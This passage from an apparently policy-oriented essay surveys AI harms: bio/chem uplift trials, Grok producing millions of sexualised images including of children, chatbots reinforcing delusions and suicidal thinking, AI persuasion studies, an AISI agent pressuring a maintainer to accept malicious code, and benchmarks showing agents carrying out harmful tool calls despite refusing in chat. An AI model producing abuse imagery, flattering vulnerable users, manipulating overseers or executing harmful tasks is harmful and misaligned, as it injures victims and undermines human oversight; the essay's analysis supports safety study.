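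This exercise didn't measure uplift in the strict sense, because every team had the model and the time saved was the graders' guess. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, whose system card appeared in September, the specialist teams did slightly better. But the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the non-specialists', so the model may well have made up for most of the missing expertise.

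The same company's exercises on actual weapons were less impressive. Five teams of three used Mythos 5 to try to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Chemists with the model did significantly better than chemists without it, but there were only seven in one group and three in the other. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of two out of four, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero.

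Ratings like these are a weak basis for such an important judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* makes this criticism in detail. It agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the model, but objects that the conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts and that no outside body checked it.

### Should we worry about novices or experts?

Both laboratory trials tested novices, but there is a good argument for studying experts instead. Someone with training knows what to ask, notices wrong answers and can already do much of the practical work, so better models should help experts first. By the time a trial shows that models help novices, experts may have been getting that help for years. Some past attackers were also well trained. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with advanced scientific degrees,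 and the FBI concluded that a senior American biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

The reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would try to kill huge numbers of people given the means, a country of 300 million would contain about 300 such people. If 200,000 of its residents had doctorates in biology, on average only 0.2 of those 300 would have one. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous. The gap could be that large, however, if a novice's chance of success is close to zero, in which case tripling it would make little difference.

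The evidence is mixed on whether experts or novices gain more. In OpenAI's 2024 study the biologists improved more than the students, and Anthropic found that people with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5. But several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned Anthropic that this might be an illusion, since people are bad at recognising errors outside their own field. The findings on Mythos 5.1 support that warning, because users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while the rest carried them forward.

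People with a biology degree who lack one or two crucial skills may be the most worrying case. They could already do most of the laboratory work, and they far outnumber virologists. Testing them in a laboratory would be more useful now than another trial with complete beginners. Righetti also wants researchers to start piloting trials with teams of experts, but he warns in the METR essay that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is original.

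There is some evidence that models can help with real experiments. *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes how OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory method over several rounds of testing. This wasn't a controlled trial, so it doesn't show how much better the scientists did than they would have alone. But it suggests that the weak results with novices may not carry over to people who can put a model's suggestions into practice.

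### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic's safety policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. CB-2 concerns new weapons, including ones that could cause far more harm than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

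Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2 during 2026. In April, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help capable groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met a literal reading of this definition just by making people more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June, a model had to substitute for the scarce experts whose knowledge is the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of this, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The new definition is more precise but harder to meet, and Mythos 5 might have met the old one.

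A developer can't prove that a model crosses either threshold without somebody building a weapon, so it has to act on weaker evidence. Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It calls this a precaution, taken because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Anthropic still doesn't say that its models definitely cross CB-1. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it says it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having that ability, and it applies the same protections to the new one. Similarly, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach the high-risk class in its own framework, and was expanding its safety tests because it feared that models would soon give novices real uplift.

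Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models in Active Site's trial, with its classifiers off. The results came out nine months after Anthropic decided to take its precaution, and they couldn't rule out a doubling of novices' success, so they don't show that the precaution was unnecessary. At most, they suggest that the safeguards were in place before there was much need to stop novices. Righetti thinks safeguards should be in place that early. Good filters take months to build, and running them early gives a developer time to reduce the number of harmless questions they block.

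Under the precautionary argument, a developer needs safeguards whenever it can't rule out danger. Weak testing therefore justifies them as well as evidence of danger does, and a trial with ten people will rarely rule out anything. This weakness matters little for a narrow filter against weapons, which affects ordinary users little, but it makes the argument less convincing for broad restrictions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it also restricted the model's use for advanced biology research in general, which affects many more legitimate scientists. It later narrowed the filters.

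Anthropic has also made stronger public claims than its trials support. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. The trials described here couldn't establish that, because their control groups had the internet but no rival model. A trial that gave one group the best closed model and another the best open-weight model would show how much help someone would lose if the closed model refused and they switched to the open one. In its risk assessments, Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. This avoids the "boiling frog" problem, where small increases in risk go unnoticed as they add up, but it can't show what one company's safeguards still prevent when people can use other current models.

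How long a developer can wait for better evidence depends on whether it can still restrict the model after release. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the filters, and Righetti argues in the METR essay that a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The developer of an open-weight model can't add filters to copies people have already downloaded, so it would need the results before release.

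## Illegal images and text, where generation is itself the harm

The clearest counterexample to the view that only agents are dangerous is a sexual image of a child, or an intimate image of a real person made without their consent. A model can produce either by answering one request, without planning or acting autonomously. The image does harm without any further steps, whereas an answer about biology does harm only if the person who gets it then succeeds at a lot of difficult work. In Britain, making either kind of image is a crime even if nobody else sees it, and sharing it harms the victim again.

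The marginal-risk objection is also much weaker here, because a fake intimate image of someone is a new injury to that person, even if many such images of other people are already online.

Sexual images of children are illegal whoever asks for them, apart from narrow exceptions such as police work, so a filter can work from the image alone. Intimate images of adults are harder to filter, because the same image may be lawful if the person agreed to it and criminal if they didn't. This isn't quite content harm in Li and Zhao's sense, because consent is a fact outside the image, much as the traveller's approval is outside the booking agent's tool call. But a developer can avoid having to establish consent by making the model refuse to undress any real person, and most users would lose little.

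The case is less direct when the child in the image doesn't exist. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) argues that even wholly synthetic material risks normalising and perpetuating sexual violence against children. The US Supreme Court was less convinced by arguments of this kind in 2002, when it struck down a ban on sexual images of children made without any real child. Prosecutors can still use obscenity law against some of these images.

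### Grok in the winter of 2025 to 2026

On 29 December 2025, the social network X released a feature that let users alter photographs of real people, according to the news aggregator Newswav. The feature ran on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users flooded Grok's account with requests to sexualise photographs of women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, Musk at first joined in by reposting altered pictures of himself and others.

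X first blamed users, warning through its safety account in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, RTTNews reported. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying customers, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people. X also banned editing real people into revealing clothing and blocked the feature where it was illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. But the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people after that, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

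There are two main estimates of the scale. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and put the share that were sexualised images of women at no less than 41%, or 1.8 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, covered 11 days and included men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in that time, and sorted them with the help of AI. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, which gives

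12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million.

CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images sexualised children. This figure is less certain than the 3 million estimate because it comes from only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any sorting mistakes would widen it. The sampling error for the 3 million is only about 30,000 either way.

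A bigger uncertainty is how many of the images were illegal. CCDH didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, and "sexualised" is a broader category than any in criminal law. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH's figure is an estimate rather than a minimum, and it includes images that only appear to show children. Still, if only one in ten of those 23,000 were illegal, Grok would have made about 2,300 illegal images of children in 11 days. None of the agent accidents disclosed in 2026 is known to have injured nearly as many people.

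xAI seems to have done little to prevent harm. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X had published three of these assessments, and Vergnolle found that none evaluated Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

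Regulators reacted quickly but have been slow to reach decisions. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. On 3 February it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Two weeks later it announced an audit in which its researchers would test Grok on X from their own accounts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that on 14 October the regulator dropped the part of the investigation about protecting children from pornography, at least for now, to concentrate on illegal content. It was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional finding.

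The EU opened investigations of X under its platform and data protection laws, as iKNOW Politics' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* describes. Vergnolle wrote on 3 December that the outcome of the platform investigation would test whether the EU can enforce its rules at all, since nobody seriously disputes that child abuse material is illegal.

### Counting AI-made abuse images

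The most widely cited figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse material online and works to remove it. Its analysts identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, up 14% on 2024, according to the IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,440, and that 2,230 of these were in the most severe category under British law.

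If each year's total includes the videos, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Offenders may not have made fewer, because the IWF counts only what its analysts find and can recognise as AI-made. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’: AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery, report finds* (2026) reports that the analysts rely partly on visible mistakes in the picture, so more synthetic images will probably pass as photographs as generators improve.

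The Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives a steeper increase because it counts reports, each of which can contain many images. The charity received 491 reports containing realistic AI-made material in 2025, up from 193 the year before. It confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, so about one in 635 involved material it had identified as AI-made.

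Under-18s in Britain can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the child believed someone had faked, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these fakes may not involve AI, and greater awareness of the service could explain part of the rise.

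None of these figures is directly comparable with CCDH's 23,000. IWF analysts check each item against a legal standard, but they can't measure everything on the internet. CCDH's estimate covered everything one product posted, without attempting that legal check.

### Who is liable?

| | The user who makes or requests the image | The platform that carries it | The developer or supplier of the tool |
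|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal crimes cover sexual images of real or identifiable children, and publishing intimate fakes without consent | Must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | Little specific federal duty, but Minnesota penalises companies that let users make intimate fakes |
| United Kingdom | Commits a crime by making sexual images of children, or by creating or requesting intimate fakes | Must assess risks, limit illegal content and remove it quickly | New offences cover tools made or adapted for producing such images |
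| European Union | National criminal law applies and varies between countries | Very large platforms must assess and reduce risks | May not sell a tool intended for this, or one that foreseeably does it without adequate safeguards |

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. A year later, platforms also became legally required to remove such images within 48 hours, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The Act is a poor substitute for refusals by chat models, because it doesn't punish making a fake of an adult and platforms only have to act after someone has published the image.

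Minnesota went further with a law that Fortune (2026) calls the first of its kind in the country. Since 1 August 2026, the law has barred site operators and software developers from letting users make fake nudes of identifiable people without their consent. Each violation can cost $500,000, according to The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI’s bid to block Minnesota’s ban on nudify apps*.

xAI sued, arguing that the law violates free speech. It accepted that the state probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and distributing such images, but objected to punishing AI platforms for helping to create a lot of lawful expression, MPR News (2026) reported. Its examples included satirical pictures of President Trump and of Musk. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to Minnesota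 Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The constitutional question remains open.

British law already made it illegal to make, possess or distribute AI-generated child abuse images. In February 2026, after the Grok scandal, the government also brought into force an offence of creating or requesting fake intimate images, as Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* explains. But the law leaves a gap in companies' duties. Ofcom could investigate X because users share posts there, but Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom warned the law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots.

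The Crime and Policing Act, passed in April 2026, is meant to narrow this gap. UKTN (2026) reported that the Act already requires chatbots to protect users from illegal content, but Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* says it lets the government extend existing duties to AI services, which seems the more careful reading. The Act's new offences apply to image generators made or adapted for abuse, so they may not cover a general chatbot with weak filters. In late August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still listed the offence for child abuse image generators as not yet in force.

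The EU has the strictest rule for developers. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned providers from selling a system whose intended purpose is to make child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The ban also covers a general system if two conditions hold:

1. Such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse.

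The AI Act lists refusal training and content filters among the possible safeguards, so they are now part of how developers comply with the law. For large companies, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The Act's rules for "deployers", the people and organisations using a system, exclude private non-professional use, which leaves most individual offenders to national criminal law.

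For adults, the ban covers only realistic images of an identifiable person that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it wouldn't cover every image in CCDH's count. Enforcement may also be slow to begin. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) notes that the Commission is consulting on guidelines until 8 January 2027. Earlier in 2026, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that it was still undecided how national authorities and the EU's AI Office would divide responsibility.

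Developers also face a legal problem when they test their own safeguards, because a test that gets past the safeguards can create illegal material. The EU ban exempts such testing only where national law provides a defence.

### Open-weight generators

The main objection to relying on chat safeguards is that they don't cover open-weight image generators, which produce much of this material. The share is hard to estimate because a finished image doesn't reliably show which tool made it. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* describes other tools outside the big chatbots, from apps that openly advertise sexualised images to ordinary face-swapping software. Euronews (2026) reports more than 705 million downloads of apps for making fake pornography.

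But these tools were available before December 2025, and people still made about 3 million sexualised images within days of getting an easier one, Grok. Many of these people had probably never installed an image generator and wouldn't have done so if Grok had refused. Grok also posted its pictures on a large social network, where they could reach the victim and people the victim knew.

The earlier formula for attacks averted becomes simpler here, because a person who gets the image needs no further success:

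images prevented = N × s × (1 − e).

*N* is now the number of harmful images people would get from the model without safeguards, *s* is again the share that safeguards stop, and *e* is the share of those stopped images that people then get elsewhere. Suppose *N* is CCDH's figure of 23,000 images in 11 days and safeguards stop 80% of them. If people made half of the stopped images elsewhere, the safeguards would still prevent 9,200. If they made 95% elsewhere, the safeguards would prevent 920. These percentages are invented, but even 920 images in 11 days is far more than the fraction of an attack per year in the earlier example.

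The objection is stronger for committed offenders, who have good reason to avoid a service that keeps records, so chat safeguards probably do little to stop them. Developers of open-weight models can still act before release, for example by removing sexual material and pictures of children from the training data. The EU ban also applies to these models, although a developer is probably not liable if a user has to retrain the model substantially before it will produce the illegal images.

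### Images compared with text

Another objection, which is mostly right, is that Grok's failure was in image generation and so is weak evidence about text. A service that edits photographs can check the uploaded picture and the edited one, as well as the written request. Evidence that such checks would have prevented harm doesn't show that refusing written questions about chemistry prevents harm.

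Text is also much less often illegal in itself. The EU ban covers images, video, audio and similar material, but not written stories. Britain has some offences that involve only text, such as possessing written advice on how to sexually abuse children, and general obscenity laws in Britain and the United States can apply to stories. A threat is usually a crime only when someone sends it. The case for refusing to write most harmful text must therefore rest on what the text leads someone to do or how it affects the reader.

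A defender of the agent-only view could also reply that Grok took an action when it published images on X. Removing its ability to post would have reduced the harm without any refusals. But Grok posted a single reply to each request rather than pursuing a goal over many steps. The separate app could also give a user the same kind of image privately, and the user could then post it.

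## Harm to the person in the conversation

A chat model can also harm the person it is talking to, even when it uses no tools and the person hasn't misused it. After months of conversation, a lonely teenager may be more convinced that life isn't worth living, or a frightened man more certain that someone is stealing his thoughts. A user who wants honest advice may get flattery, and a voter may change their mind because the model made thirty claims in ten minutes, some of them false.

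### How many users are in distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. In a given week, about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so the first two shares come to

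0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people, and

0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people.

Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the figures together would count them twice.

These estimates are rough because the conversations are so rare. OpenAI warns that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will also flag people who are fine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800,000 users were planning suicide in a given week. A detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else would flag about 1.2 million people. Nearly half of those flags would be false alarms, and the detector would still miss 160,000 people in danger.

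Even a perfect count wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About one in twenty American adults has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service this large will have many suicidal users. Some of them probably turned to ChatGPT because they were already in crisis. It may have made some of them worse and helped others, but the weekly share wouldn't show either effect.

To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without it or with a different version of it. They can't ethically assign suicidal people to a model they expect to do harm, but they could compare users who received a safer version early with users who received it later. The company's own records wouldn't be enough, since they contain what people typed but not what happened to them afterwards.

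Even a small effect could matter. If conversations led one in 10,000 of those 1.2 million people to harm themselves when they otherwise wouldn't have, that would be 120 people in one week. If the same conversations also stopped one in 5,000 from harming themselves, the model would have prevented twice as much harm as it caused. We can't tell from OpenAI's figures which is closer to the truth.

### What the courts have decided

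No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app company's review of court records.

The best-known case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that it caused the death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, since a model can recommend a helpline and still say harmful things elsewhere in the conversation.

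Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, faced similar claims earlier. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, alleging that the app caused it. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead and declined to treat the output as speech at that stage. She also held that the app counted as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

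That ruling decided only that the claims could proceed. The parties settled, and Garcia's case ended on 15 October 2026 without a finding on whether the app caused her son's death. Moen reports that three other families' suits against Character Technologies ended the same way that month. The company had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that it was also short of revenue. The bankruptcy therefore isn't good evidence about the merits of the lawsuits.

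Many more claims against OpenAI are still undecided. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October, four months after Florida filed its own. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they weren't. They also allege that it used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. The same complaints cite the Hugging Face break-in, so the states are evidently concerned about both chat harms and agent harms.

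Families have brought their own cases, and a San Francisco court is handling many of them together. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December that they were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. One new suit concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, alleges that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Two other plaintiffs say months of conversation made them psychotic.

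Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff who already had bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions. Even if his account of the chats is accurate, it is hard to establish how his illness would have progressed without them.

A chat model could plausibly reinforce a delusion because training on human ratings tends to reward agreement, and the model's earlier answers become part of the input for its later ones. If a man says that aircraft are following him and the model agrees, its next answer builds on a conversation in which both sides have said so. A friend would probably get worried or tired at some point, but a chatbot is available all night. This explanation doesn't establish how often the harm occurs, and neither do lawsuits, because people sue when something has gone badly wrong.

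### Why a refusal can make things worse

Refusal works best when someone asks for a specific thing they shouldn't have. A suicidal user may ask for such a thing, and the model should withhold it. But if the model then ends the conversation, it abandons someone who has just disclosed, perhaps for the first time, that they are in danger.

Often the user hasn't asked for anything the model should refuse. A man who describes the aircraft isn't asking for forbidden information, and by the family's account, neither was Mathias Habib. A filter that checks one message at a time could pass every message in a conversation that does serious damage as a whole.

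OpenAI therefore trains its models to stay in the conversation. In its example of a good answer to the man with the aircraft, the model acknowledges his fear, tells him plainly that no outside force can insert thoughts into his head, and offers a calming exercise. It then suggests talking to a doctor or friend and asks what frightens him most. With a user who prefers the chatbot to real people, the model should be friendly but encourage the user to spend time with others.

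The company has also changed the software around the model. It sends some sensitive conversations to models that handle them better and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes plans to strengthen protections for teenagers and let users add a trusted contact.

More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. Some of them compared the new GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations, while an automated grader compared it with the previous GPT-5:

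| Conversations about | Drop in bad answers, rated by clinicians | Good answers before, automated | Good answers after, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The automated results show a much larger improvement than the clinicians' ratings. On emotional reliance, bad answers fell by 94% in the automated tests, from 50% to 3%, but by only 42% in the clinicians' ratings. Some difference is expected because the two comparisons used different older models. OpenAI also used the same definitions of a good answer to train the model and to grade it, which may have inflated the automated scores. Clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so they also disagree about what a good answer is. The tests graded the model's answers and did not measure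 whether users were safer afterwards.

A false alarm does less harm with this approach than with blocking. A virologist whose question is wrongly refused gets no answer, but a novelist whom the model mistakes for a suicidal person only has to read a kind question. Developers can therefore accept more false alarms to miss fewer people in danger. That no longer holds if an alarm leads the company to call a parent or the police.

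People may also be less likely to avoid safeguards here. Someone planning an attack has a reason to look for a model that will help, but a person developing a delusion usually isn't looking for a more harmful chatbot. Making the one they already use safer should therefore prevent most of the harm it would have done. The exception is someone attached to a particular character, who may well leave for an app with fewer protections.

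### Laws on companion chatbots

American states have begun to require measures of this kind. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares laws in twelve states, three already in effect and the rest due in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, detect signs of suicidal thinking, and refer the user to help. Ten add protections for minors, such as limits on sexual content and on techniques that make children emotionally dependent.

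Oregon's law also requires companies to have a further response, based on clinical practice, for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing the crisis resources. This addresses the problem raised by OpenAI's defence in *Raine*, where there were at least a hundred referrals and the later ones presumably added nothing.

California has the most detailed rules. Its first law took effect in January 2026, and a stronger one, Adam's Law, followed in September. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. From July 2027, companies that allow children must assess risks before releasing a new chatbot and turn off long-term memory by default. If a child seems to be in imminent danger, the company must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

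New York already had one of the twelve laws, but that law had no extra protections for minors. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the state added a law in October banning twelve kinds of unsafe feature in chatbots for children, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These companion chatbot laws can also apply to apps that aren't sold as companions. California's definition covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. The definition applies whether or not the system can also act through tools.

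### Can a chat model change people's minds?

Persuasion is easier to study than self-harm, because researchers can ethically assign people at random to argue about tax policy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations.

In the main design, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human trying to persuade them. Participants then rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

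The debaters moved people by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters against the AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

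The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the AI was about three times as effective. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

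When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had the ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of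 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

The two studies are compatible, since both found that a conversation devoted to one issue can move people a lot, at least for a while. Velez and colleagues add that few people would choose such a conversation, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. The 21-point effect might also have shrunk with time. If it faded as much as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about three points would remain.

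Other evidence suggests that models' ability to persuade isn't the main limit on their influence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Yet *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of comparable effects outside studies, although every campaign has access to the technology. Campaigns have always had trouble getting voters to pay attention, and a better argument has no effect on voters who never read it.

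The 1-point result shouldn't reassure anyone about delusions or self-harm. The covert chatbot could argue only when an economic policy came up, and it argued against what the person believed. Someone with a delusion may raise it every day for hours, and an overly agreeable model reinforces it. The average over 3,160 people would also hide a severe effect on two or three of them.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with a language model shifted people's opinions even when the model had no explicit instructions to persuade. Refusing requests to persuade wouldn't prevent this, but training models to be accurate and to present more than one side might. Shorter answers might too, though they would be less useful to people who want detail.

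### Small effects on a billion people

More than a billion people use AI, so an effect too small for any one person to notice can still be large in total. If 100 million voters used a secretly slanted assistant and it shifted their support for a policy by 1 percentage point, a million people would change sides. The effect adds up this way only if the assistant pushes people in the same direction. Random biases on different subjects would mostly cancel out, so the danger comes mainly from a developer, or someone who has tampered with the model, choosing a side. Refusing harmful requests protects against misuse by users, but it doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation.

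Self-harm affects only a small share of users, but those few may lose their lives. The chatbot's benefits to everyone else don't make up for that, which is a reason to have safeguards even if the model does more good than harm overall.

People who worry mainly about agents can reply by comparing the expected number of lives saved. Suppose better handling of distress would save 500 lives a year, an invented figure. About eight billion people are alive, so work that reduced the chance of human extinction by one in 16 million would save the same number on average. Someone who puts the risk from autonomous AI at several percent will easily believe that a year of good research could reduce it by more than that.

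That may justify moving researchers to work on agents, but it's a less convincing reason for a company to neglect the people already using its product. Nobody can measure a reduction of one in 16 million, so the research might achieve nothing, whereas clinicians can at least check whether a model's answers to suicidal users have improved. The two kinds of work also draw on different people, since a psychiatrist who writes example answers for a user in crisis probably wouldn't otherwise be designing sandboxes.

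Persuasion also matters in the catastrophic scenarios. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a misaligned system could use it to influence the people who audit it. Many limits on agents depend on a person's approval, and that person relies on what the agent tells them about the action. The AISI agent was already trying to win approval by persuasion when it pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

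## Do refusals learned in chat hold when the model can act?

The agent-only view assumes that teaching a model to refuse in chat does little to restrain it as an agent. The most direct test is whether a model that refuses a harmful request in chat also refuses to carry it out with tools.

Early results were discouraging. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 110 openly malicious tasks and variations on them. GPT-4o refused only 49% and Mistral Large 2 only 1%, even though no one tried to trick them. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports another early test, in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o went along with 74% of harmful requests, compared with 12% for the same model in chat.

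Experiments from 2026 give a more detailed picture. Refusals carry over to tool use in part, and how much depends heavily on the model.

### Refusing in words after making the call

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as agents in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each agent had four or five simulated tools, such as a database of patient records, and fixed software rules determined which tool calls were forbidden. Most of the harmful requests used known methods of getting around refusals. The researchers varied the instructions and ran each combination three times, which produced 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 with harmful requests and the rest with legitimate ones.

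Their benchmark, GAP, looks for runs in which a model's words and its tool calls disagree. A run counts as a gap when

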